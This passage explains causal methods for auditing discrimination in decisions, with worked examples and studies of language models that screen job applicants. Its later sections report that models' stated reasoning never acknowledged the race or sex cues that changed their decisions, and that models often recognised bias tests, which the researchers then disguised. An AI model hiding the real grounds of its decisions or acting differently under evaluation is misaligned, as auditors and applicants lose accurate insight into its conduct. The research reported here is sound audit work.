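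The university example has no spurious part, because nothing in it affects both sex and admission. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) shows how large that part can be. It describes a hypothetical employer in a state that forbids discrimination based on past convictions. Among the applicants, 99% of men and 1% of women have a conviction.

| | Hired with a conviction | Hired without a conviction |
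|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Both sexes, as recorded | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Both sexes, if a lottery decided who had a conviction | 3.5% | 12.5% |

In the records, people with a conviction have a 0.8-point higher chance of a job, because nearly all of them are men and the employer prefers men. The lottery shows that a conviction lowers the chance of a job by 9 points. The spurious part is the recorded gap minus this effect, 0.8 − (−9) = 9.8 points, which is enough to hide the discrimination against people with a conviction.

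### When records are enough to calculate the parts

No record shows the decision that someone would receive as a woman in the department they would have chosen as a man. Under certain assumptions, however, the natural direct effect equals an expression that contains only recorded rates, known as the mediation formula:

Σ over *d* of [*P*(admitted | woman, *d*) − *P*(admitted | man, *d*)] × *P*(*d* | man)

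For the 29-point gap this gives 0.2 × (15 − 20) + 0.8 × (55 − 60) = −5 points, as before.

According to Nabi and Shpitser, the formula requires that no hidden factor affect any two of sex, department choice and admission once the auditor has accounted for recorded background factors. It also requires that the decision a person would receive as a woman in a given department be statistically independent of the department they would choose as a man. No experiment can test this second condition, because we can't observe the same person as both a woman and a man.

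The formula can be badly wrong if a hidden factor exists. In the earlier example, where state residence was unrecorded, it gives zero for both the direct and indirect effects. The actual effects were −20 and +20 points, which offset each other. Adding residence to the formula as a background factor corrects both figures.

Researchers disagree about what to do when such a factor is missing from the records. Nabi and Shpitser hold that the problem then can't be solved without further assumptions, and that it is better to wait for a better method than to make an improper correction. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, suggest fitting a statistical model that includes the hidden factor. Another method, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) attributes to Wu and colleagues, calculates upper and lower bounds on the effect. Bounds suit an audit better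 than a fitted hidden factor, because the effect estimated with a fitted factor may depend more on the chosen form of the model than on the records.

### Criteria for an unfair influence

An auditor who splits a gap into parts still has to judge which parts are unfair. The main causal criteria differ in how they let the auditor make that judgement and in how much the auditor needs to know.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, treat every effect of a protected characteristic as suspect. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with characteristic *a* and other features *x*,

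*P*(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other value *a*′ of the characteristic. *U* stands for background factors that nothing in the model causes. To check the condition, the auditor infers a person's likely background factors from their record, changes the characteristic, and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the person's other features.

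Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges this group, although it never uses race. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs removes the unfairness, because a red car then counts as a sign of aggression only to the extent that it is unusual for the driver's group.

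Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. They claim that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence.

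The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument fails if part of the gap is spurious. An employer that preferred men but ignored convictions would make the same decision about each applicant with or without a conviction, yet it would hire people with convictions more often because more of them are men. Kusner and colleagues could answer that sex, as a cause of convictions, should also count as protected, since they say the same of a mother's race when race is protected. Plečko and Bareinboim find this requirement unrealistic because unmeasured historical processes can link race to age or location.

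They also point out that two effects can cancel out, a problem that matters more for audits. In their example, women do better work than men, and a biased executive pays men more for work of the same quality. If the two effects are equal in size, each woman earns exactly what she would earn as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive is biased.

Path-specific fairness avoids this by examining only the causal paths that the auditor considers unfair. Nabi and Shpitser start from a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same". They equate this question with the natural direct effect. Other cases may also require forbidding an indirect path. A fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accountancy, so the path from sex through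 the test result to the hiring decision can be fair for one job and unfair for the other.

Nabi and Shpitser remove an unfair effect by replacing the estimated probability distribution with the closest one in which the effect is acceptably small. Their predictions then average over all the variables on the unfair paths, which discards information about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam correct those variables instead. Suppose women average 55 on a test and men 65, and the auditor considers the difference unfair. A woman who scores 62 is 7 points above the women's average, so her corrected score is 72, which is 7 points above the men's. If the auditor considers every path unfair, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

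Judging every path in a large diagram is tedious, so Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables instead in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A sceptical auditor objects to every path from the characteristic to the prediction unless a resolving variable blocks it. A resolving variable is one whose dependence on the characteristic the auditor accepts. A benevolent auditor accepts every path unless it passes through a variable the auditor has labelled a proxy. The choice between these approaches determines which position needs justifying. For the lender that approves people with a steady income, a sceptical auditor needs a reason to accept the use of income, while a benevolent auditor needs a reason to reject it.

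Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination through an intervention. For any two values *p* and *p*′ of the proxy, the prediction *R* must satisfy

*P*(*R* | *do*(proxy = *p*)) = *P*(*R* | *do*(proxy = *p*′))

Deleting the proxy from the inputs removes its influence only if the proxy does not affect the other inputs. Suppose the proxy is a neighbourhood index, each extra point on the index adds two points to an applicant's savings score, and the model outputs that score. To cancel the index's influence, the model has to subtract twice the index from the savings score, so it needs the index as an input.

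Legal exemptions often concern particular features. The US Equal Pay Act, for example, allows a pay difference between the sexes if merit or seniority explains it. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) starts with a list of critical features, such as weightlifting ability for firefighters, and separates the disparity these features account for from the rest.

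Tracing the arrows in a causal diagram does not always separate a fair influence from an unfair one. Suppose an employer randomly assigns applicants one of two versions of a coding test. Men pass version 1 and fail version 2, and women do the opposite. Half of each sex passes, so neither the result nor the version alone reveals anyone's sex. But a model that hires people who passed version 1 or failed version 2 hires all of the men and none of the women. Sex affects its decisions only through the test result, so a path-based analysis that exempts the result would excuse the whole disparity. Dutta and colleagues would not exempt the disparity, because it arises only when the model also uses the version number. They list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and prove that no measure calculated from observed data alone has all six.

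Plečko and Bareinboim ask for a less detailed diagram. Their standard fairness model has only four groups of variables: the protected characteristic, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The auditor can leave out the arrows within each group but must assume that there is no hidden confounding between groups, except between the characteristic and the confounders. They apply the model to a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. The share of people classified as high-risk is 9 percentage points higher among non-white people than among white people. Age and sex are the confounders, and earlier offences and the degree of the charge are the mediators. The auditor must still judge whether earlier offences justify part of the gap. Kusner and colleagues point out, in another example, that arrest records partly reflect where a city sends its police.

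| Approach | What the auditor must assume | Which judgement the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | A full causal model, with equations and background factors | Which characteristics are protected |
| Path-specific fairness (Nabi and Shpitser; Chiappa and Gillam) | A diagram, and enough further assumptions to identify the effect along the unfair paths | Which paths are unfair |
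| Resolving variables and proxies (Kilbertus and colleagues) | A diagram, and usually equations to remove a proxy's influence | Which variables are resolving, or which are proxies |
| Exempted features (Dutta and colleagues) | A full causal model for the complete measure, or none for weaker versions | Which features are critical |
| Standard fairness model (Plečko and Bareinboim) | Which variables are confounders or mediators, and no hidden confounding between the groups | Which influences a business needs |

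The approaches can give different results even if everyone accepts the same diagram. The university with the 24-point gap fails counterfactual fairness, because many women would have applied to the easy department had they been men. It passes under the other approaches if the auditor accepts department choice as a legitimate factor.

### What unlimited experiments cannot show

Some criteria depend on what would happen to the same person under two different decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, examine one called principal fairness, using the example of cancer surgery. It divides patients into four types. Surgery would save some who would otherwise die and kill others who would otherwise live. A third type would survive with or without surgery, and a fourth would die either way. Principal fairness requires the hospital to operate on men and women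 at the same rate within each type.

A randomised trial measures the share of patients who survive with surgery, *m*<sub>1</sub>, and without it, *m*<sub>0</sub>. If surgery would kill a share λ, it must save a share *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> + λ. Any λ from zero up to the smaller of *m*<sub>0</sub> and 1 − *m*<sub>1</sub> fits the trial. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of the two survival rates more precise but would not narrow this range, because no patient can both have surgery and go without it.

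The unknown share can change what an auditor concludes. Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for all severe cases and no mild ones, and that 80% of male patients and 50% of female patients are severe cases. Trials show that surgery raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases, while 80% of mild cases survive with or without it. At least two accounts fit these results:

- Surgery never kills anyone. The patients whom it would save are then all severe cases, and the system recommends surgery for every one of them, men and women alike.
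- Surgery never kills a severe patient, but it would save 20% of mild patients and kill another 20%. The system then recommends surgery for 80% of the men whom it would save and only 50% of the women.

An auditor can exclude the second account by assuming monotonicity, which means that a positive decision never makes anyone's outcome worse. This assumption sets λ to zero and, if the diagram is also right, makes principal fairness identifiable. But it is doubtful here because surgery has known risks.

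*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proposes replacing principal fairness with benefit fairness, which requires that people with the same expected benefit, given their recorded features, receive the decision at the same rate regardless of group. The system above satisfies it because it treats all severe cases alike. An auditor can estimate expected benefit from data, but the criterion is also less demanding. In the paper's example, men are more severely ill because women have regular screening and are diagnosed earlier. Benefit fairness alone allows the resulting difference in treatment.

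Counterfactual fairness has the same limitation. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if there are mediators, an auditor cannot determine whether it holds, even with unlimited observational data and a correct diagram. Kusner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the auditor already has the equations.

### Can sex or race change while all else stays the same?

All of these calculations compare people with versions of themselves whose sex or race is different. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this model of discrimination "is wrong" because discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Recognising discrimination therefore requires an account of the social meanings and practices that make up a racial category, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings. Most earlier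 critics had objected instead that nobody can manipulate a person's race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams. They compare sex with religious status, which consists of beliefs, practices and doctrines rather than causing them. A diagram with one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to career objectives implies that an analyst could cut either arrow without changing sex itself. But if tending towards certain subjects is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, cutting the arrow to department choice changes the category, so there is no "sex on its own" that could cause a 5-point direct effect.

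The objection matters in practice because an auditor must first choose which alternative worlds to consider, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) observes. In the university with the 29-point gap, the admission rate "if these women had been men" would be 5 points higher if they chose the same departments, and 29 points higher if they chose as men usually do. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, adds that switching race without changing anything else treats race as only skin type or physical appearance. An essay in the magazine Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the objection also applies to path-specific methods, since they still switch race at the top of a diagram and follow its effects down.

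One common reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives about a person, as researchers do when they send employers identical applications under different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference and say its supporters commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies such as names, visual features or the languages people speak at home. An auditor can change these without deciding what race is, but still has to explain why a particular proxy stands for it.

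Nabi and Shpitser support this approach with an analogy. A nicotine patch separates the effect of nicotine from the effect of smoke, although cigarettes always deliver both. Similarly, the entry for sex on an application form can change while the applicant's upbringing stays the same.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a more formal defence. They say that nobody intends to literally set a protected characteristic, and that the counterfactual quantities have a precise meaning within a causal model. This answers the complaint that race cannot be manipulated, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubt that such a model describes sex or race correctly.

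For AI systems, the replies are most convincing when an audit asks only what the model responds to. The entry for sex is a separate input, and an auditor can change it without settling what sex is. The objection is stronger against claims about how applicants' lives would have gone. Natural indirect effects and counterfactual fairness both depend on such claims.

Causal assumptions also affect which inputs the auditor should change. Suppose a hiring model marks down graduates of women's colleges. An auditor who changes the entry for sex but keeps the college the same will find no direct effect. Whether the model is responding to education or to sex then depends on whether the audit counts attending a women's college as part of sex, which the auditor has to decide before running the test.

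## What does changing the input reveal?

An auditor with query access can submit the combinations of features that never occur in the audited data. This method, counterfactual input testing, has five steps:

1. Choose the rival hypotheses. For the lender, one is that the model responds to steady income and the other is that it responds to postcode N.
2. Build inputs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs, such as an application with a steady income and another postcode.
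3. Keep everything else in the application the same, so that nothing else can explain a change in the output.
4. Repeat the test on many applications, and several times on each one if the model's output varies at random.
5. Compare the outputs for the same application with and without the change, and see which hypothesis predicted them.

A single application was enough to tell Model 1 from Model 2 because each follows one simple rule. Most real models weigh many features at once, so changing the postcode may affect the decision only for applicants close to the cutoff. An auditor who tested only one very strong applicant could miss the effect.

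### Varying income and postcode separately

Suppose the lender's model also considers savings and existing debts. The auditor takes 100 applications with different savings and debts and submits each in four versions, one for each combination of income and postcode. The table shows the percentage that the model would approve under each of four hypotheses.

| Version | Income only | Postcode only | Each helps separately | Only the combination helps |
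|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, postcode N | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Steady income, other postcode | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| No steady income, postcode N | 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| No steady income, other postcode | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This is a two-by-two design, with two features that each take two values. The hypotheses differ only in the middle rows, and the audited data contain only the combinations in the top and bottom rows.

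If each feature helps separately, a steady income adds 40 points whatever the postcode, and postcode N adds 20 points whatever the income. If only the combination helps, neither feature adds anything without the other, but together they add 60 points. Statisticians call this second case an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. In that case, an auditor who started from the bottom row and changed one field at a time would find no effect of either feature and would wrongly clear the model.

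If all four versions had the same approval rate, the model would be using neither feature. The auditor would then have to look for another feature that correlates with both in the records, such as the employer's name, and the design would not help identify it.

### Experiments on human employers

Social scientists had used this method on people for decades before anyone applied it to AI. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send written applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and compare the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan used one in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) to avoid a problem much like Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis. Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so a racial gap in ordinary employment data may reflect something only the employers saw.

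Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and gave one of each a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. A white-sounding name yielded as many more callbacks as eight more years of experience. They assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

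The experiment varied both names and résumé quality in a two-by-two design. Among applicants with white-sounding names, stronger résumés drew nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but the improvement was smaller for African-American-sounding names. Because of this interaction, an experiment with only weak résumés would have understated the racial gap in callbacks.

### The Heckman and Siegelman critique

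The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a perfectly matched experiment can give the wrong answer. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out their argument and offers a remedy.

A résumé shows only part of an applicant's productivity. Suppose the hidden part averages zero among both black and white applicants but varies more among white ones. If the employer interviews applicants whose total productivity exceeds a bar, the chances of an interview are:

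- white applicants: Φ((*q* − *c*)/σ<sub>W</sub>)
- black applicants: Φ((*q* + γ − *c*)/σ<sub>B</sub>)

Here *q* is the quality that the résumé shows, *c* is the bar, and σ is the spread of the hidden part in each group. The term γ is negative if the employer marks black applicants down and zero if not. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With σ<sub>W</sub> = 2 and σ<sub>B</sub> = 1, the formulas give:

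| Quality of the résumés | Penalty for black applicants | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the bar | None | 31% | 16% |
| 1 point above the bar | None | 69% | 84% |
| 1 point above the bar | 0.5 points | 69% | 69% |

An employer who applies no penalty seems to discriminate against black applicants if the résumés are weak and against white applicants if they are strong. Weak applicants get an interview only if their hidden part is exceptionally good, and strong applicants are rejected only if theirs is exceptionally bad. Both extremes are more common among white applicants, the group with the wider spread. In the last row, the employer does apply a penalty, but it doesn't show in the interview rates.

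Neumark's remedy is to vary résumé quality, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done. An extra point of quality changes the value inside Φ by 1/σ, so in this example it changes twice as much for black applicants as for white ones. The researcher can use this difference to work out the ratio of the spreads, and then the penalty. The method assumes that a given qualification raises perceived productivity equally in both groups, so identifying the penalty again requires an assumption about employers.

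Some problems with experiments on employers disappear when the decision-maker is a model. Earlier studies sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors knew the purpose of the study and could never be matched exactly. Testing a model that reads only text requires no actors, so neither problem arises. The model can also assess the same application under two names in separate sessions, whereas an employer who received both versions would become suspicious.

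The argument about hidden productivity still applies, but only to what explains a gap. If only the name differs and the output reliably changes, the model is responding to the name. It may have learned in training that ability varies more in one group, and may use this as Heckman and Siegelman's employer does. Whether this is allowed depends on the audit's standard. Neumark notes that US employers may not make assumptions about race or sex differences in characteristics they cannot observe.

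A model's decision threshold affects audit results, just as an employer's does. With yes-or-no decisions, the size and even the direction of a gap can depend on how strong the test applications are. An auditor should therefore vary the applications' quality, or ask the model for scores as well as decisions.

### Language models that assess job applicants

Large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can assess a job application from written instructions alone. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested eight of these models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The researchers used the 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded a video interview.

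OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first rated the unaltered applications from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but received at least a 4 less often. The estimates were imprecise, and it was impossible to tell from the ratings whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband or wife. To check that the changes worked, they prompted the models to identify each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.

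The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, although the racial gaps were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. GPT-3.5 gave similar results when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance. Replacing the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia made no real difference either.

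A test that swaps names can only detect bias that depends on names or the other details it changes. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on the gaps between real applicants, and that the models could still infer race and sex accurately from what remained. A model that received no names would pass a name-swap test but could still penalise applicants for the group it inferred.

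### When realistic context brings out bias

Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that the result of a swap can depend on other parts of the input. They put different names on real résumés from information technology workers, asked models whether to interview each candidate, and instructed them not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four models with publicly available weights recommended interviewing black and white candidates at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

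The researchers then added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and version. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

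Small changes to the task had large effects. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before deciding, but it came back when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone, leaving too few acceptances for a gap in interview rates to show.

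Meta's description of its culture mentions "people from all backgrounds", so the models might have been following the company's stated wishes. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting every such phrase, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in the published version of their hiring audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), that similar gaps came from post-training, a later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases, among other things. That would explain the direction of the gaps, but neither study tested it.

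The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex as a justification. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged the signal. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have concluded that race and sex played no part.

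### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by changing activations inside the four models whose weights were available. They first ran each model on a separate set of invented decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gave a direction **u** of length 1 that carried information about race, and the same method gave another for sex. They then moved every activation **v** to a neutral position *b* along each direction. For a single direction, the formula is:

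**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The product **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the change, **v**′ · **u** equals *b* for every applicant. (A steering vector, by contrast, pushes activations along a direction to strengthen or weaken a concept.)

The correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

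The correction also helped to interpret a result that changing inputs could not explain. The researchers had removed the names from some résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The historically black colleges Howard and Morehouse signalled black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory signalled white ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges, but colleges also differ in prestige and specialities, so the models might have been responding to education rather than race.

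Correcting the race direction greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had derived the direction from scenarios that did not involve these colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The evidence is not conclusive, because the direction could also carry information about something correlated with race, such as social class.

### Tests on newer models

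*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released over three years. Each model decided whether to advance each candidate in 24,024 pairs, which were identical except that one candidate had a black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap.

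A name can change individual decisions even when the average gap is close to zero. Each of the later models made different decisions within at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total, and in models with no gap the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. Some of these changes may have been reactions to particular names rather than to race. An auditor could check this by swapping one white-sounding name for another and counting how often the decision changes.

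The distinction also matters for attempts to remove bias. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that a simple use of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the inputs, does not ensure that a model meets fairness requirements for individuals.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and emergency medical care, and put 40 different names on each one. The models had to rate an application, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four candidates. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

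Such a result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Additional hiring tests ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 ranking places for black-sounding names. In lending and medical care, the tests could have missed larger penalties.

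The order in which candidates were listed affected these rankings at least as much as their names did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, although the difference between the two effects was not significant. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of race.

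Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side test with reworded instructions, candidates with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but their applications were weaker. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

These results do not show that the bias Karvonen and Marks found has disappeared. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, but they also used short instructions without company descriptions and turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible. Either change could explain the smaller gaps. Running Karvonen and Marks's longer instructions on the newer models would separate the two explanations.

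*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models with different wordings of job advertisements. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered the scores of female candidates, while language that stressed cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The bias in these tests was the opposite of the one Karvonen and Marks found, so a verdict from one setting may not hold in another.

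### What else a name can signal

A name may suggest social class as well as race, so employers who respond to a name are not necessarily responding to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check the education of mothers who had chosen each first name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and the name's callback rate. They also reasoned that if employers were inferring class from names, a good address should have helped applicants with African-American-sounding names more than applicants with White-sounding names, but it did not.

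Those checks concern employers in two American cities, and a model may have learned other associations. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class, and they note that names differ in how foreign they seem. An auditor could separate race from class with another two-by-two design that uses names suggesting different class backgrounds within each race.

Names also suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were distinctive among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. Gao and colleagues used names from the same list for entry-level jobs in 2026, when people born in those years were around 50. The suggested age would distort the comparison between races only if one group's names seemed older than the other's. An auditor can avoid this problem by matching names on typical year of birth.

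### When fixing a proxy hides the bias

Changing only the group label can miss bias that acts through a proxy, as with the graduates of women's colleges. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts the salaries of six highly educated employees from their race, education and suburb.

| | Suburb A | Suburb B |
|---|---|---|
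| White employees | Two, both above 50,000 | One, at or below 50,000 |
| Black employees | One, above 50,000 | Two, both at or below 50,000 |

Changing an employee's race without changing the suburb never alters the prediction, so the model passes the test. Yet it predicts a high salary for two of the three white employees and only one of the three black employees, although all six have the same education and, in the example, the suburb is irrelevant to what someone should earn.

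Xu and colleagues trace the error to a collider, a variable that two others both affect. In their example, race and salary both affect where people live. Comparing people within a suburb can then create a misleading association between race and salary. For instance, if black employees need a higher salary than white employees to get a home in suburb A, the black residents of A will be better paid, on average, than black employees overall. Looking only at residents of A could hide a pay gap in the workforce as a whole.

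The proposed solution is to compare employees matched on the causes of salary, such as education, but not on its effects. This requires a causal diagram, which the method takes from the regulator's policy, so an error in the policy would carry over into the audit.

The simple swap correctly shows only that this model does not respond to the race field. The model does respond to the suburb, which an auditor would discover by changing the suburb as well. An auditor should therefore vary likely proxies for race along with the race field.

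### Inputs that no real applicant would submit

An altered application may be unlike anything the model receives in normal use. If an auditor changes an applicant's income to zero but leaves a full-time job on the form, the contradiction itself may affect the model's output. The output would then reveal little about how the model handles applications from people who are out of work.

The way a test signals group membership can also be unrealistic. *Linguistic Triggers* described candidates with an explicit demographic label, and a further test without the label identified the label as the main cause of the bias. Real applications seldom state race so directly, so the effects may not be the same size in practice.

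Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking, and the models always declared a tie. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Because the models always declared a tie, the rankings could not reveal a preference. The ties do not show that the models were hiding one, however, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

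Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the four candidates applications of different quality. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so the researchers could still isolate the effect of the name. The models never declared a tie in these rankings, and identified the request as a bias test, unprompted, only 2% of the time.

### Checking what a rewrite has changed

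Some signals are spread throughout a text, so an auditor cannot change them by replacing one field. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice from six families of models, cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites a study of how nine models handled anonymised résumés, which found that the prose still revealed demographic identity. To test for such effects, an auditor may have to ask another language model to rewrite the text, and that model may change more than the auditor intended.

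In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) developed a way to check these rewrites. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training examples, words such as "never" and "not" in the second sentence often accompany a contradiction, so a model could rely on these words without working out what the sentences mean.

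The check has five steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the suspicious pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences.
2. A short program confirms that the pattern has gone.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relationship is still the same.
4. If the rewrite fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again, up to a set limit.
5. The researchers compare the tested model's predictions for the original and the accepted rewrite.

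Removing negative words lowered BERT's estimated probability of a contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average. Of ten patterns that correlated with an answer in the training data, nine influenced BERT and six influenced RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest correlation had no detectable effect on either model, but the researchers had only 27 usable pairs for that pattern and could have missed a real effect.

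A person also checked 100 of the accepted rewrites. The pattern was gone in 98, and the correct answer had not changed in 94. Some of the errors were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. If an auditor rewrote a cover letter to change its dialect, a similar slip could make the applicant sound less confident, and the model might respond to that rather than to the dialect.

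Even a rewrite that passes both checks may differ from the original in length, tone or vocabulary. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot keep every other property fixed. They often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one of them. An auditor can estimate the side effects of rewriting by having the same language model reword each text without removing the pattern. If the tested model's output changes just as much, the rewriting may have caused the original change.

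## What can be learned when the auditor cannot choose the inputs?

Some auditors cannot submit their own inputs. A lender may refuse query access or may have retired the system before anyone complained. These auditors can look for a natural experiment, an event outside the decision process that changes one candidate cause but not the other.

Suppose the postal service redraws the boundary of postcode N and transfers several streets to the neighbouring postcode. The residents keep their jobs, so their next loan applications combine a steady income with a postcode other than N, a combination absent from the original 200 records. If 30 of them apply, Model 1 approves all 30 and Model 2 refuses all 30. The auditor can then tell the models apart without submitting any applications.

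This inference is valid only under certain conditions:

- The event changes the candidate cause. The lender's system has to receive the new postcodes, not keep using old ones it has on file.
- The people it affects are comparable to the people it does not affect. If the postal service moved the boundary because of a new block of luxury flats, the transferred streets may now have richer applicants.
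- The event affects decisions only through that cause. If home insurers charge more in the new postcode, residents will save less, and the model may be responding to their savings.
- The lender keeps the same model throughout.

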